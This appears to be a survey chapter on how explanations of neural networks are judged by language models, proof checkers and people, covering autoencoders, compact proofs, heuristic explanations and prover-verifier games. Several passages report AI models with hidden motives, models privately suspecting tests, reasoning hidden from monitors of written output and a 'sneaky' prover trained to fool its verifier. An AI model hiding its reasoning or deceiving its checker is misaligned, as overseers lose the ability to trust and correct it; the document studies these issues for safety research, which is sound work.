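Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test that avoids much of the trouble with classifiers. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. AI agents then tried to discover the motive without access to the training data. They succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The comparison shows how much the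 explanations contributed, because the task was unusual enough that the agents could rarely find the answer without them. Anthropic treats the result cautiously because the hidden motive was artificial.

Some claims are harder to test because nobody knows the right answer. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the autoencoder's text indicated 16% of the time that Claude suspected a test, although Claude never wrote this in its own output. In ordinary conversations with users who had agreed to share their data, the figure was below 1%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe what the model believed, so they changed the situation and checked whether the measurements changed as expected. For instance, the autoencoder's text showed less suspicion after they made the tests more realistic. Another language model graded the explanations and agreed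 with the researchers on 97% of a sample of 186. This agreement is evidence that the grader read the explanations correctly, but not that the explanations were true.

In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) scores explanations without a judge. Feng trained a model to write example texts that strongly activate a given residual stream direction, which is a pattern in the activity that passes from layer to layer of a language model. To score an example, a program runs it through the original network and measures how closely the resulting activity matches the pattern. The examples activated 89% of the sparse autoencoder features that Feng had held back from training. False statements in an example don't matter, because the example makes no claim about the network. The method makes explanations easier to check, but readers have to work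 out for themselves what the examples have in common.

Other tools, such as the Jacobian lens, produce single words instead of paragraphs. The lens translates the activity in a network's intermediate layers into words that the network is disposed to produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards groups of activations that gave poor results, and report that it reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. Someone still has to interpret the words, and an idea that no single word expresses may not appear clearly.

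These tools have become more important for safety as models do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning. A monitor that reads only a model's written output may therefore miss more of its reasoning. In May 2026, Anthropic considered that natural language autoencoders needed too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation. In December, Lindsey wrote that concern about unstated reasoning had made it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly.

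## What is measured when an automated checker is the judge?

An automated checker only follows fixed rules, so it can't supply what an explanation leaves out, as a language model judge can. The rules determine what it measures. Proof checkers test whether a conclusion follows from its premises, while simpler programs count bits, parts or computing steps.

### Relying on a proof that nobody has read

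A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which must be an axiom, a definition, or a line that follows from earlier ones by one of a few permitted rules. One such rule allows "B" after "A" and "if A, then B". A proof checker tests each line against the rules. It doesn't need an overview of the argument, so a proof with two million lines differs from a short one only in how long it takes to check. A person who misjudged one line in ten thousand would make about 200 mistakes in a proof of that length.

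The kernel, or trusted core, of a proof checker is the part that applies the rules. In systems such as Lean, it is a small program surrounded by much larger ones that help people search for proofs. Those larger programs may contain errors, and so may a proof by a person or an AI model, but the kernel rechecks every line and rejects any invalid proof. People therefore have to trust only the kernel and the computer it runs on. Because the kernel is small, experts can read it closely, and other programmers can write independent versions and compare the results. Someone still has to read the statement being proved and its definitions, since the kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Mathematicians already accept some theorems on this basis.

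### Guaranteeing the accuracy of a small network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed judging explanations of neural networks by the proofs they make possible. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, from different random starting points. Each takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is trained to output the largest. Each has a single layer with one attention head, a component that determines how much each number in the input affects the output. On average, the networks are correct on 99.92% of the $64^4$ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

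Each proof has two parts. One is a program $C$ that takes a network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, $Q$, that this number is never too high:

$$C(M) \le \text{accuracy of } M \quad \text{for every network } M \text{ of this design.}$$

Anyone who accepts $Q$ can run $C$ on a particular network and get a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. The complete proof consists of $Q$ and a record of every step in the run. Since the record is far longer than $Q$, Gross and colleagues measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations $C$ performs.

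A program that always returns 0 satisfies the inequality, but its guarantee is vacuous. At the other extreme, a brute-force program finds the exact accuracy by running the network on every input, but this takes about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) operations.

To find something in between, the researchers worked out how the networks solve the task. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers. Each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4, so 42 gets about twelve times as much weight as 40. The head then copies the most heavily weighted number to the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 7,000.

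The proof they call cubic uses part of this explanation. Its program checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues proved that success on these inputs implies success on the rest. To cover the input 10, 17, 42, 30, for example, the program only has to check inputs that end in 30, have 42 as their largest number, and fill the remaining places with those two numbers and either 10 or 17. This works roughly because attention takes a weighted average, and an average can't be worse than the worst value in it. The sub-cubic proofs save more work by grouping all numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst case for the group.

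| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
| Cubic | 0.9531 | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The sub-cubic proof in the table is sixteen times shorter than the cubic proof, but its guaranteed accuracy is another 25 points lower. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, and some of the shortest proofs guaranteed almost nothing.

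The savings in computation grow with the size of the task. For networks that read twenty numbers instead of four, brute force would take $2^{148}$ operations, far more than any computer could perform. A cubic proof still guaranteed 88.4% accuracy with $2^{29}$ operations.

These are not yet complete formal proofs of the kind Lean checks. Gross and colleagues wrote out $Q$ but not the records of the runs. They also left the small gap between exact arithmetic and computers' rounded arithmetic for later.

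### Why understanding shortens a proof

The last column of the table measures how much a proof leaves unexplained. It gives the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure the proof relies on is really there. Brute force assumes no structure, so it treats the network as a table with 64 output scores for each of the $64^4$ inputs, which makes $64^4 \times 64 = 2^{30}$ entries. The cubic proof divides the network into parts and leaves a few smaller tables, mostly 64 by 64, with about $2^{14}$ entries altogether.

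Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which suggests that finding a short proof requires understanding the network. One improvement shows how understanding helps. Suppose a network's score is the sum of two parts that depend on the same number. The parts are 10 and 0 if the number is 1, and 0 and 10 if it is 2. The score is always 10, but a proof that uses the worst case for each part separately can guarantee only 0. The sub-cubic proofs had this problem. Gross and colleagues noticed that some parts of the network depend strongly on one number and hardly at all on another, so they moved the average effect of the important number from one part to the other before taking the worst case. This raised the guarantee from 0.349 to 0.702 with almost no extra computation.

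The guarantee also depends on how faithful the explanation is to the network. Several proofs replaced the full attention calculation with a single pattern in which larger numbers get more weight. These proofs were equally long for every network, but their guarantees were stronger for networks that followed the pattern more closely. An unfaithful explanation weakens the guarantee because the proof has to allow for every difference between the explanation and the network.

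A fair comparison of explanations, however, has to consider proof length as well as the guarantee. Across all the strategies, proofs that used more understanding gave weaker guarantees, because they compressed the network more and lost more detail. Gross and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary and say that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the networks. They add that the length of a proof depends on the proof system, just as Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language.

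### Noise

A proof must cover the worst case for everything its author doesn't understand. This is a serious problem because trained networks contain many small irregularities that do little harm in practice. For example, the attention calculation in these networks multiplies four matrices. Replacing the final product with a simple pattern introduces only a small error. Simplifying each matrix separately saves work, but the proof must then allow for the four small errors reinforcing one another. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee vacuous.

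The problem gets worse with more layers. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be the largest possible error after layer $l$, let $K_l$ be the most by which that layer can magnify a difference, and let $t_l$ be the new error that arises in the layer. Then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + t_l.$$

If every layer can double an error, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to about 10 after ten layers, even with no new errors. In a real network the errors may mostly cancel, but a proof can't assume that they do without showing why. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason that a person could understand.

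### Progress on larger networks

The original networks lacked the component called an MLP, which contains most of the weights in a typical language model. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, extended the method to networks that have one. These networks add two numbers $a$ and $b$ and give the remainder after division by 59. Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral:

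$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

Here $c$ is a possible answer, $k$ is one of a few frequencies the network uses, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one narrow rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. The positions and widths of the rectangles can therefore be used to bound the MLP's error without trying every pair of inputs. The computation required grows only in proportion to the number of weights. The guarantee covers only the MLP, not the accuracy of the whole network.

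People had to devise all of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate the work with crosscoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use a single dictionary of features to describe many layers. In principle, one general procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof. When the researchers tried this on a model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, they got non-vacuous limits on the error within a single MLP layer, but the guarantee for the whole model was vacuous.

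Much of the error came from features that affect the same neuron at the same time, because the proof treats each feature separately. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders to let one feature dominate each neuron. When they kept only the dominant feature, the layer retained about 60% of its performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Even without a proof, this result is useful because it measures how independently the features work.

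Another way to handle larger models is to prove a narrower claim. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from a mechanism that researchers have observed on one input, such as an attention head that copies an earlier word. It then tries to guarantee that the mechanism works for every input within a limited distance of that one. The method works on pretrained transformers and can distinguish published findings that look equally good on a single input. But its guarantees are narrower than those of Gross and colleagues, which cover all inputs.

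Larger networks also raise a problem that better mathematics won't solve. A proof needs a formal definition of success. That definition is easy to write when the task is finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formal definition of honest advice.

### Choosing between rival explanations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses compact proofs to investigate the two contradictory explanations that prompted Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework. In the main version of the task, a network receives two of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and must output the result of applying one after the other.

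Bilal Chughtai and colleagues concluded in 2023 that such networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Dashiell Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the neurons instead detect whether the result belongs to certain sets called cosets, such as all the rearrangements that move the second object to the fourth place. Wu and colleagues proposed a third explanation. They found that the neurons have properties that both teams had noticed, and worked out how groups of neurons combine to produce the answer.

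The checker is a program that takes an explanation and the network's weights and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The program must never return more than the true accuracy, even if the explanation is false. As with a proof checker, nobody has to trust the source of the explanation.

The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each input, it calculates how far the right answer's score leads the highest wrong score in this network. It also calculates the most by which the real network's lead could differ. If the right answer leads by 5 points and the difference can't exceed 3, the real network must also be right. The guarantee is the share of inputs that pass this test. Under the third explanation, the idealised network treats all inputs symmetrically, so one run is enough to establish its accuracy.

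The coset explanation gave an accuracy guarantee of 0% for all 100 networks. The third explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.2 seconds for brute force. For about half the networks it guaranteed nothing. When Wu and colleagues examined these failures, they found that many of the networks didn't fit their explanation, for instance because some necessary neurons were missing. They had not realised this before they tried to write the proofs.

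A guarantee of 0% does not refute the coset explanation, because whoever translates the explanation from words into a program may assume the worst unnecessarily. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a good guarantee as strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous one as only weak evidence against it. Stander's team had supported the coset explanation by changing values inside a network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues got similar results when they repeated those tests on a network that couldn't have been using cosets, so the tests were not strong evidence either.

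The successful explanation did better because it removed more of the work of checking the network. It is not the shortest to state, because it includes both teams' observations and adds to them. Compact proofs measure how much checking work an explanation removes, which can be a lot even if the explanation needs unfamiliar mathematics.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded Gross and colleagues' work, doubts that proofs can ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that the standard of proof is too strict because it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, though there is no reason to expect anything else. ARC would accept the estimate of one tenth until someone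 points out a pattern that changes it, and calls this kind of argument a heuristic explanation.

A program that uses such arguments would resemble a proof checker. As ARC describes it, a proof checker takes a statement and a proof, while a heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression and some arguments about it. The estimator returns a best guess instead of a verdict. For the networks that find the largest of four numbers, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the guarantees from the shorter proofs. But a best guess can be wrong if the network contains a pattern that nobody has found.

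ARC measures the quality of an explanation by surprise accounting:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

Both terms are in bits. The first counts the coincidences that the explanation describes, and the second measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we know those coincidences. ARC's example is a logic circuit that outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves of the circuit receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results.

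| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR, not AND | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The bottom half is the exact opposite of the top half | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each output carries one bit of surprise, the same as a coin toss. An OR gate outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, so once we notice the OR gate, each "true" output has only $\log_2(1/0.75)$, or about 0.42, bits of surprise. The last explanation removes all the surprise, because either a statement or its negation must be true.

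In this example, people would also find the lowest-scoring explanation the most satisfying, but the score is calculated without reference to people. If a network has memorised a list of facts, a table of those facts might have millions of entries, but ARC says the table is a good enough explanation unless another explanation has lower total surprise.

Surprise accounting also needs background assumptions. Noticing the OR gate counts as one bit only if AND and OR were equally likely beforehand. If nine gates in ten were normally OR, it would count as about 0.15 bits. Someone has to choose these probabilities, like the language for Kolmogorov complexity.

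ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* argues more directly that explanations need not be readable. It says that finding an explanation people can understand is probably much harder than finding "any explanation at all". For a model with 175 billion weights, ARC considers an explanation with as many as 175 billion parameters. No person could understand an explanation that large, but a computer might be able to search for it while training the model.

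Even this may underestimate how large an explanation can be. ARC's counterexample is the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to write. Explaining one regularity in the game may require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells, so the explanation can be larger than the system it explains. ARC hopes that searching for the explanation would still be feasible, because a pattern that matters must appear often enough for the game to produce it by chance.

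Such an explanation could still be useful. Suppose a model predicts that a camera will show a smiling person. This may be because it predicts that a person will be there or that someone will tamper with the camera. ARC wants a program that uses an explanation of the normal case to detect when the prediction has a different cause. The program would raise an alarm without anyone reading the explanation. This is a good argument against requiring every explanation to be readable. People would still have to decide which behaviour to explain and what to do about an alarm.

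ARC's method is far from working on such a model. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, intended as difficult tests for anyone trying to understand networks completely. In *AlgZoo*, an explanation of a network is an estimate of its loss derived from its internal mechanism. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, set the practical target that this estimate be at least as accurate as one from running the network on random samples with the same amount of computation. Meeting this target can be difficult even for tiny networks, such as those that find the second-largest number in a list.

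There has been more success with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) approximates the distribution of activity in each layer, starting from the distribution of the inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this gave better estimates than sampling over a very wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It worked especially well for rare outputs, which matter for safety because random samples may never include them. But the method assumes that there is no hidden structure, which was correct here because the weights were random. Training creates structure that an estimator for trained networks would have to find.

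### Counting features and counting bits

Most automated scores in everyday use are much simpler than a proof. One example is the number of active features in a sparse autoencoder, which has a flaw that description length corrects.

Suppose a dictionary has 1,000 features, and a passage about a red truck activates two of them, "red" and "truck". In a dictionary with a separate feature for every pair, one million in all, the passage activates only "red truck". The number of active features falls from two to one, but the description takes about 20 bits either way, because each feature in the larger dictionary takes twice as many bits to identify. A dictionary could even have a separate feature for every state of the network. The number of active features would then always be one, the best possible score, but the dictionary would explain nothing.

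Scoring explanations by description length removes the reward for needlessly specific dictionary entries. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that it also gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size and made the resulting explanation unique. Without such a measure, researchers can keep adding features or letting more of them be active whenever an explanation fails to fit.

Description length can also favour a specific feature when that feature is common. If red trucks appeared very often, an efficient code might use only 5 bits for the combined feature, and it would be worth having. People do something similar when they say "fire engine". But the code depends on how often the feature occurs in the data, not on whether a reader has a word for it. A common pattern in the formatting of web pages could use fewer bits than "fire engine" and still take a person several minutes to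 understand.

### The cost of answering questions

A checker can also measure how much computation it takes to answer a question about a model. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Pablo Barceló and colleagues used this idea to compare types of model. For a given question, they called one type more interpretable than another if the question belongs to an easier class of computing problems when asked about the first type.

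One of their questions is how few features of an input must change to change the decision. Suppose a linear model approves a loan when $4a + 3b + 2c$ is at least 5, where $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1. An applicant with three ones scores 9. Setting $a$ to 0 lowers the score to 5, which is still enough, and setting $b$ to 0 as well lowers it to 2, so the answer is two. Changing the most important features first finds the answer quickly for a linear model of any size. For a neural network, the problem is NP-complete, so no method can always solve it efficiently unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

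Barceló and colleagues found that linear models and decision trees were both easier to question than neural networks overall, which agrees with common opinion, but neither was always easier than the other. Finding the smallest set of features that is enough to fix a decision is easy for linear models and hard for decision trees. Counting the inputs that lead to a given decision is hard for linear models but easy for trees, because one can add up the branches. Räz doubted on philosophical grounds that a single scale of interpretability covers both types, and these results give a mathematical reason for the same doubt.

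This approach measures how the worst-case amount of computation the checker needs grows as models get larger. It can't show that a particular tree with a million branches is easier to understand than a particular network with four neurons.

### Where checkers and people agree

Automated checkers and people can both save work by using regularities, such as one half of a circuit being the opposite of the other, or a network attending to larger numbers and copying them. If an explanation reduces the work of checking a network by a factor of a million, it has probably identified a real regularity, which people may be able to learn too.

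But much less work counts as small for a person than for a computer, and none of these proofs is short by a person's standard. The sub-cubic proof takes about two million operations. A computer can perform them in a fraction of a second, while a person doing one per second without a break would need 24 days. The cubic proof would take the person more than a year, and brute force more than four million years.

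The human-readable part of each proof is the argument $Q$, which Gross and colleagues leave out of their measure of length. For brute force, $Q$ takes one line: the program computes the accuracy, so its result can't exceed the accuracy. The cubic proof needs a series of theorems about weighted averages, and the sub-cubic proofs need further techniques for combining errors. Brute force is therefore the simplest and the sub-cubic proofs the most complicated when judged by how hard it is to see that the program is right, which is the reverse of their order by number of operations.

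## When do the judges agree, and when do they part?

Only a few studies have given people and models the same explanations, or at least the same kind of explanation. The two agreed most when both had to decide whether a short solution to a maths problem was correct, and when the model that wrote it had been trained to write for a weaker reader. They disagreed when people rated the texts but models only had to learn from them, when the reader needed facts that the text left out, and when training had fitted the text to one particular reader. Researchers have rarely varied these conditions one at a time, except for the size of the model judge, so some of the evidence comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

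### Solutions that a small model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tested whether people benefit when a large model learns to write for a small one. They worked at OpenAI with models of the GPT-4 family and grade-school maths problems. A large model, the prover, writes a solution $z$ to a problem $x$. A much smaller model, the verifier, gives the solution a score $v(x,z)$ from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). Let $c(x,z)$ be 1 if the solution's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. A prover $\pi$ is checkable by the verifier if two conditions hold:

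- Completeness: the prover always answers correctly and the verifier always accepts, so $c(x,\pi(x)) = v(x,\pi(x)) = 1$ for every $x$.
- Soundness: no prover $\pi'$ of the same class can make the verifier accept an incorrect solution, so $v(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$ whenever $c(x,\pi'(x)) = 0$.

A verifier should reject wrong solutions, which makes it sound, but it should also accept correct ones, since a verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Real networks do neither perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that usually accepts the prover's solutions and is hard to fool.

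Training went in rounds. In each round, a new verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from all the earlier provers, including those that had fooled earlier verifiers. The prover then trained in two roles. It earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role.

For comparison, the researchers trained another prover and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions grew longer and began to include several methods for the same question. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

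Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgements. People became slower and less accurate as the correctness-only training went on, especially on problems the model could not reliably solve. With the helpful prover, they became faster and more accurate each round. By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as easily as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, and more of the helpful prover's solutions were correct.

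This is the best evidence so far that a model judge can stand in for people. The verifier and the contractors had the same task, and each verdict was either right or wrong, so the result does not depend on how clear anyone felt the solutions were. But the evidence is narrow, because the problems were easy and their solutions fairly standard. With ten minutes instead of 45 seconds, most adults could probably check such arithmetic however badly the model had set it out. A solution can also pass this test without describing how the prover found the answer, so the result is about legibility and does not settle whether the solutions are faithful.

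Kirchner and colleagues also report that people found sneaky solutions from later rounds harder to catch. The small verifier had trouble with the same solutions, so this would be a second kind of agreement, but the evidence comes from a pilot study they describe as potentially flawed. Ten people judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have changed their accuracy.

### How large the gap between writer and judge can be

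The verifier behind the main human test used a thousandth as much compute in its original training as the prover did. Later training went similarly with verifiers that had used from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-1.8}$ (about one sixtieth) of the prover's compute, but it failed at both extremes outside that range.

With a verifier at $10^{-4}$, training became unstable. In one solution from this run, the prover wrote repeatedly that it would introduce useful notations and concepts, then multiplied 3 by 5 and got 190. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover answered well but wrote illegibly, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier can't check solutions at all, and that a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that closely resembles it. They concede that poorly chosen training settings could also explain both failures.

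These limits describe where the training works. Nobody has measured how closely people's verdicts match the verifier's at each size, and the human data for the equal-sized verifier come from the flawed pilot.

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, found a weak tendency for more capable models to explain themselves less well to weaker readers. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from twelve open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. They showed the beginning of a trace to a much weaker model, which had to finish the problem. Their main measure, transfer utility, is the weak model's average accuracy over many cut-off points, from the first 2% of the trace to the whole of it.

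More accurate models tended to write traces with lower transfer utility (a correlation of −0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the twelve models, at 81%, but came eleventh in transfer utility. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the three most accurate models and also wrote the most useful traces.

The weak readers largely agreed with each other. Rankings based on Phi-3-Mini and on Llama-3.2-1B had a correlation of about 0.90, and a somewhat stronger reader gave similar results. People may not find the same traces simple or difficult, because small language models have much more in common with each other than with a person, and Roytburg and colleagues tested no people.

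### The legibility tax

Learning to write for the verifier made the prover less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report that it solved about 60% of problems correctly, compared with 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They think their experiment may overstate it, because the prover had to use a single text both to work out the answer and to justify it.

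Kim and Lee separated these jobs. They trained one model, the solver, only to get answers right. A second model, the translator, then rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the solver's answer. They also weakened the definition of completeness, so that the verifier has to accept a solution only if the answer is correct:

$$c(x,\pi(x)) = 1 \implies v(x,\pi(x)) = 1.$$

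This definition seems better. A student who shows every step clearly but gets some problems wrong is still easy to check, yet could not count as checkable under the original definition.

On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions scored 56.9%, so translation lost almost no accuracy. A single prover, which Kim and Lee trained with a method similar to the older one, scored 22.3%.

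Kim and Lee ran no human test and observed only that the translations generally became shorter and more structured. They point out that their single prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, whereas the translator started from a finished solution. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra reasoning and not from separating the solver from the translator. They call a translation faithful if it gives the solver's answer, which is a much weaker standard than matching the solver's steps.

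Is some tax unavoidable? Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, offer a proof that it is. They define a model's language drift as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\bigr),$$

where $P(\cdot \mid x)$ gives the probability that people would write a particular piece of reasoning and answer for problem $x$, and $\pi(\cdot \mid x)$ gives the model's probability. The quantity $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the extra length that people's solutions take up in a code designed for the model's solutions. They proved that for any limit on drift, a model with a looser limit can earn a higher reward.

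The theorem is correct, but it implies less about legibility than it appears to. Suppose people get a problem wrong one time in ten. As a model's chance of making the same mistakes approaches zero, its measured drift grows without limit, even if its reasoning is as clear as a good textbook. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, and they count this as language drift too. They argue that on a problem most people get wrong, a model that wrote the usual human reasoning and then the right answer would have to mean something different by the words. That is true, but the model could instead write correct reasoning, which people seldom produce but may still be able to follow. The measure would count this as drift because it is based on what people write, not on what they can read. The theorem also does not determine how much drift a given level of accuracy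 requires.

Sullivan and Koller cite an experiment that gives a better reason to expect that making a model's reasoning more readable will lower its performance in practice. DeepSeek-R1-Zero often switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning. When its developers added a penalty for mixing languages, the text became more readable but the model performed worse.

### Text that models can use and people find tiring

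Sullivan and Koller also proved that a reward based only on final answers sets no limit on drift, because the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts does limit drift. Mild drift can be merely irritating, as in their example "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. More extreme drift can make a trace unreadable. They cite a 2025 study by Jose, who found that leading reasoning models sometimes wrote apparent nonsense amid otherwise valid reasoning. The models did considerably worse when Jose removed the nonsense, so it seems to have been useful to them.

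In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) directly compared the value of reasoning traces for people and for models. The problems listed facts about a person's life and asked a question about them, such as where else a man worked while he was employed at a certain university. They used four kinds of text: traces by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, summaries of those traces, explanations that another model wrote afterwards, and short algorithmic traces, which only name the relation between the dates and quote the relevant fact. They trained four small models on each kind of text and asked 100 people, 25 for each kind, to rate five examples.

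*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) gives the complete ratings. The second column below shows the average of the median ratings for six statements about how easy the text was to predict, follow and connect with the facts.

| Text | Interpretability (of 5) | Mental demand (of 5) | Effort (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 traces | 3.4 | 4.65 | 4.54 |
| Summaries | 4.5 | 2.87 | 2.39 |
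| Later explanations | 4.3 | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| Algorithmic traces | 4.8 | 2.31 | 2.86 |

People rated R1's traces the least interpretable, although they were the best training material for three of the four models. The algorithmic traces, which people rated the most interpretable, were the weakest of the four kinds of training material.

This shows a difference in what people and models get out of a text, but not a disagreement about simplicity, because no model judged how simple the traces were. A student can learn more from a difficult textbook than from an easy leaflet and still know which was easier. Training on a trace may also help a model for reasons that have little to do with what the trace means. In the fuller study, one small model answered 63.9% of these questions correctly after training on traces that cited the wrong facts, and 52.9% after training on correct ones. On another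 set of questions, the correct traces worked better.

R1's traces do very well when a model is the judge. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro score traces for legibility, and R1 and three other models scored above 99%. We can't tell how much of the contrast with the study by Bhambri and colleagues is due to the judges, because the two studies used different problems and asked their judges different questions. A person may be able to follow every sentence of a trace, as a high legibility score implies, and still find the whole trace exhausting.

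Length probably explains part of the contrast. In the experiments by Roytburg and colleagues, longer traces were generally more useful to weak models, with a correlation of 0.68. R1 ranked third of twelve in transfer utility but near the bottom for brevity. A trace of 4,000 tokens is perhaps 3,000 words, which a model can process in seconds but a person needs over ten minutes to read. Repetition and second attempts add little to the model's processing time and may give it another chance to pick up a step it missed.

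### Ratings of the same explanations

In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people and two language models the same explanations and the same questionnaire. A small network sorted irises into two species by the size of their petals and sepals. Some explanations used LIME, a method that lists how far each measurement pushed the network towards either species. Others showed similar flowers from the training data with the network's predictions for them. A third condition had no explanation. Thirty-eight people took part, and the researchers ran GPT-4o and Mistral 38 times each. Every judge predicted the species and rated five statements about understanding, satisfaction, completeness, usefulness and trust.

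| | Where GPT-4o's ratings differed significantly from people's | Where Mistral's did |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | none | all except understanding |
| Similar flowers | all except understanding | none |
| No explanation | all five | trust only |

Each model resembled people on one kind of explanation and differed from them on the other. GPT-4o resembled people on LIME but not on similar flowers, so a researcher who tested it on only one kind might have decided whether it could replace human raters based on which kind they chose.

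The ratings for understanding, the closest to simplicity, did not differ significantly between people and the model for either kind of explanation. This is weak evidence that they agree, because a real difference could easily go unnoticed with 38 people, and 38 runs of one model are not independent judges.

GPT-4o's ratings were also a poor guide to whether the explanations helped it. It rated both kinds far above having no explanation, but none of the explanations significantly changed its accuracy in predicting the species, though they did change people's. GPT-4o may have relied on the average measurements for each species, which every judge could see, much as the simulators in Poché and colleagues' study seemed to solve the task themselves.

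Two machine judges can disagree in the same way. Roytburg and colleagues scored traces with reward models, which developers train to predict the responses people prefer. Among correct traces, these scores had almost no correlation with transfer utility, a measure of whether a weaker model can use the trace.

Formulas raise the same problem. Sinha, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Simplicity is not as simple as you think*, studied an automated score for explanations that assign a weight to each word of a text. If $w_i$ is word $i$'s share of the total weight, the score is the entropy

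$$S = -\sum_i w_i \log_2 w_i,$$

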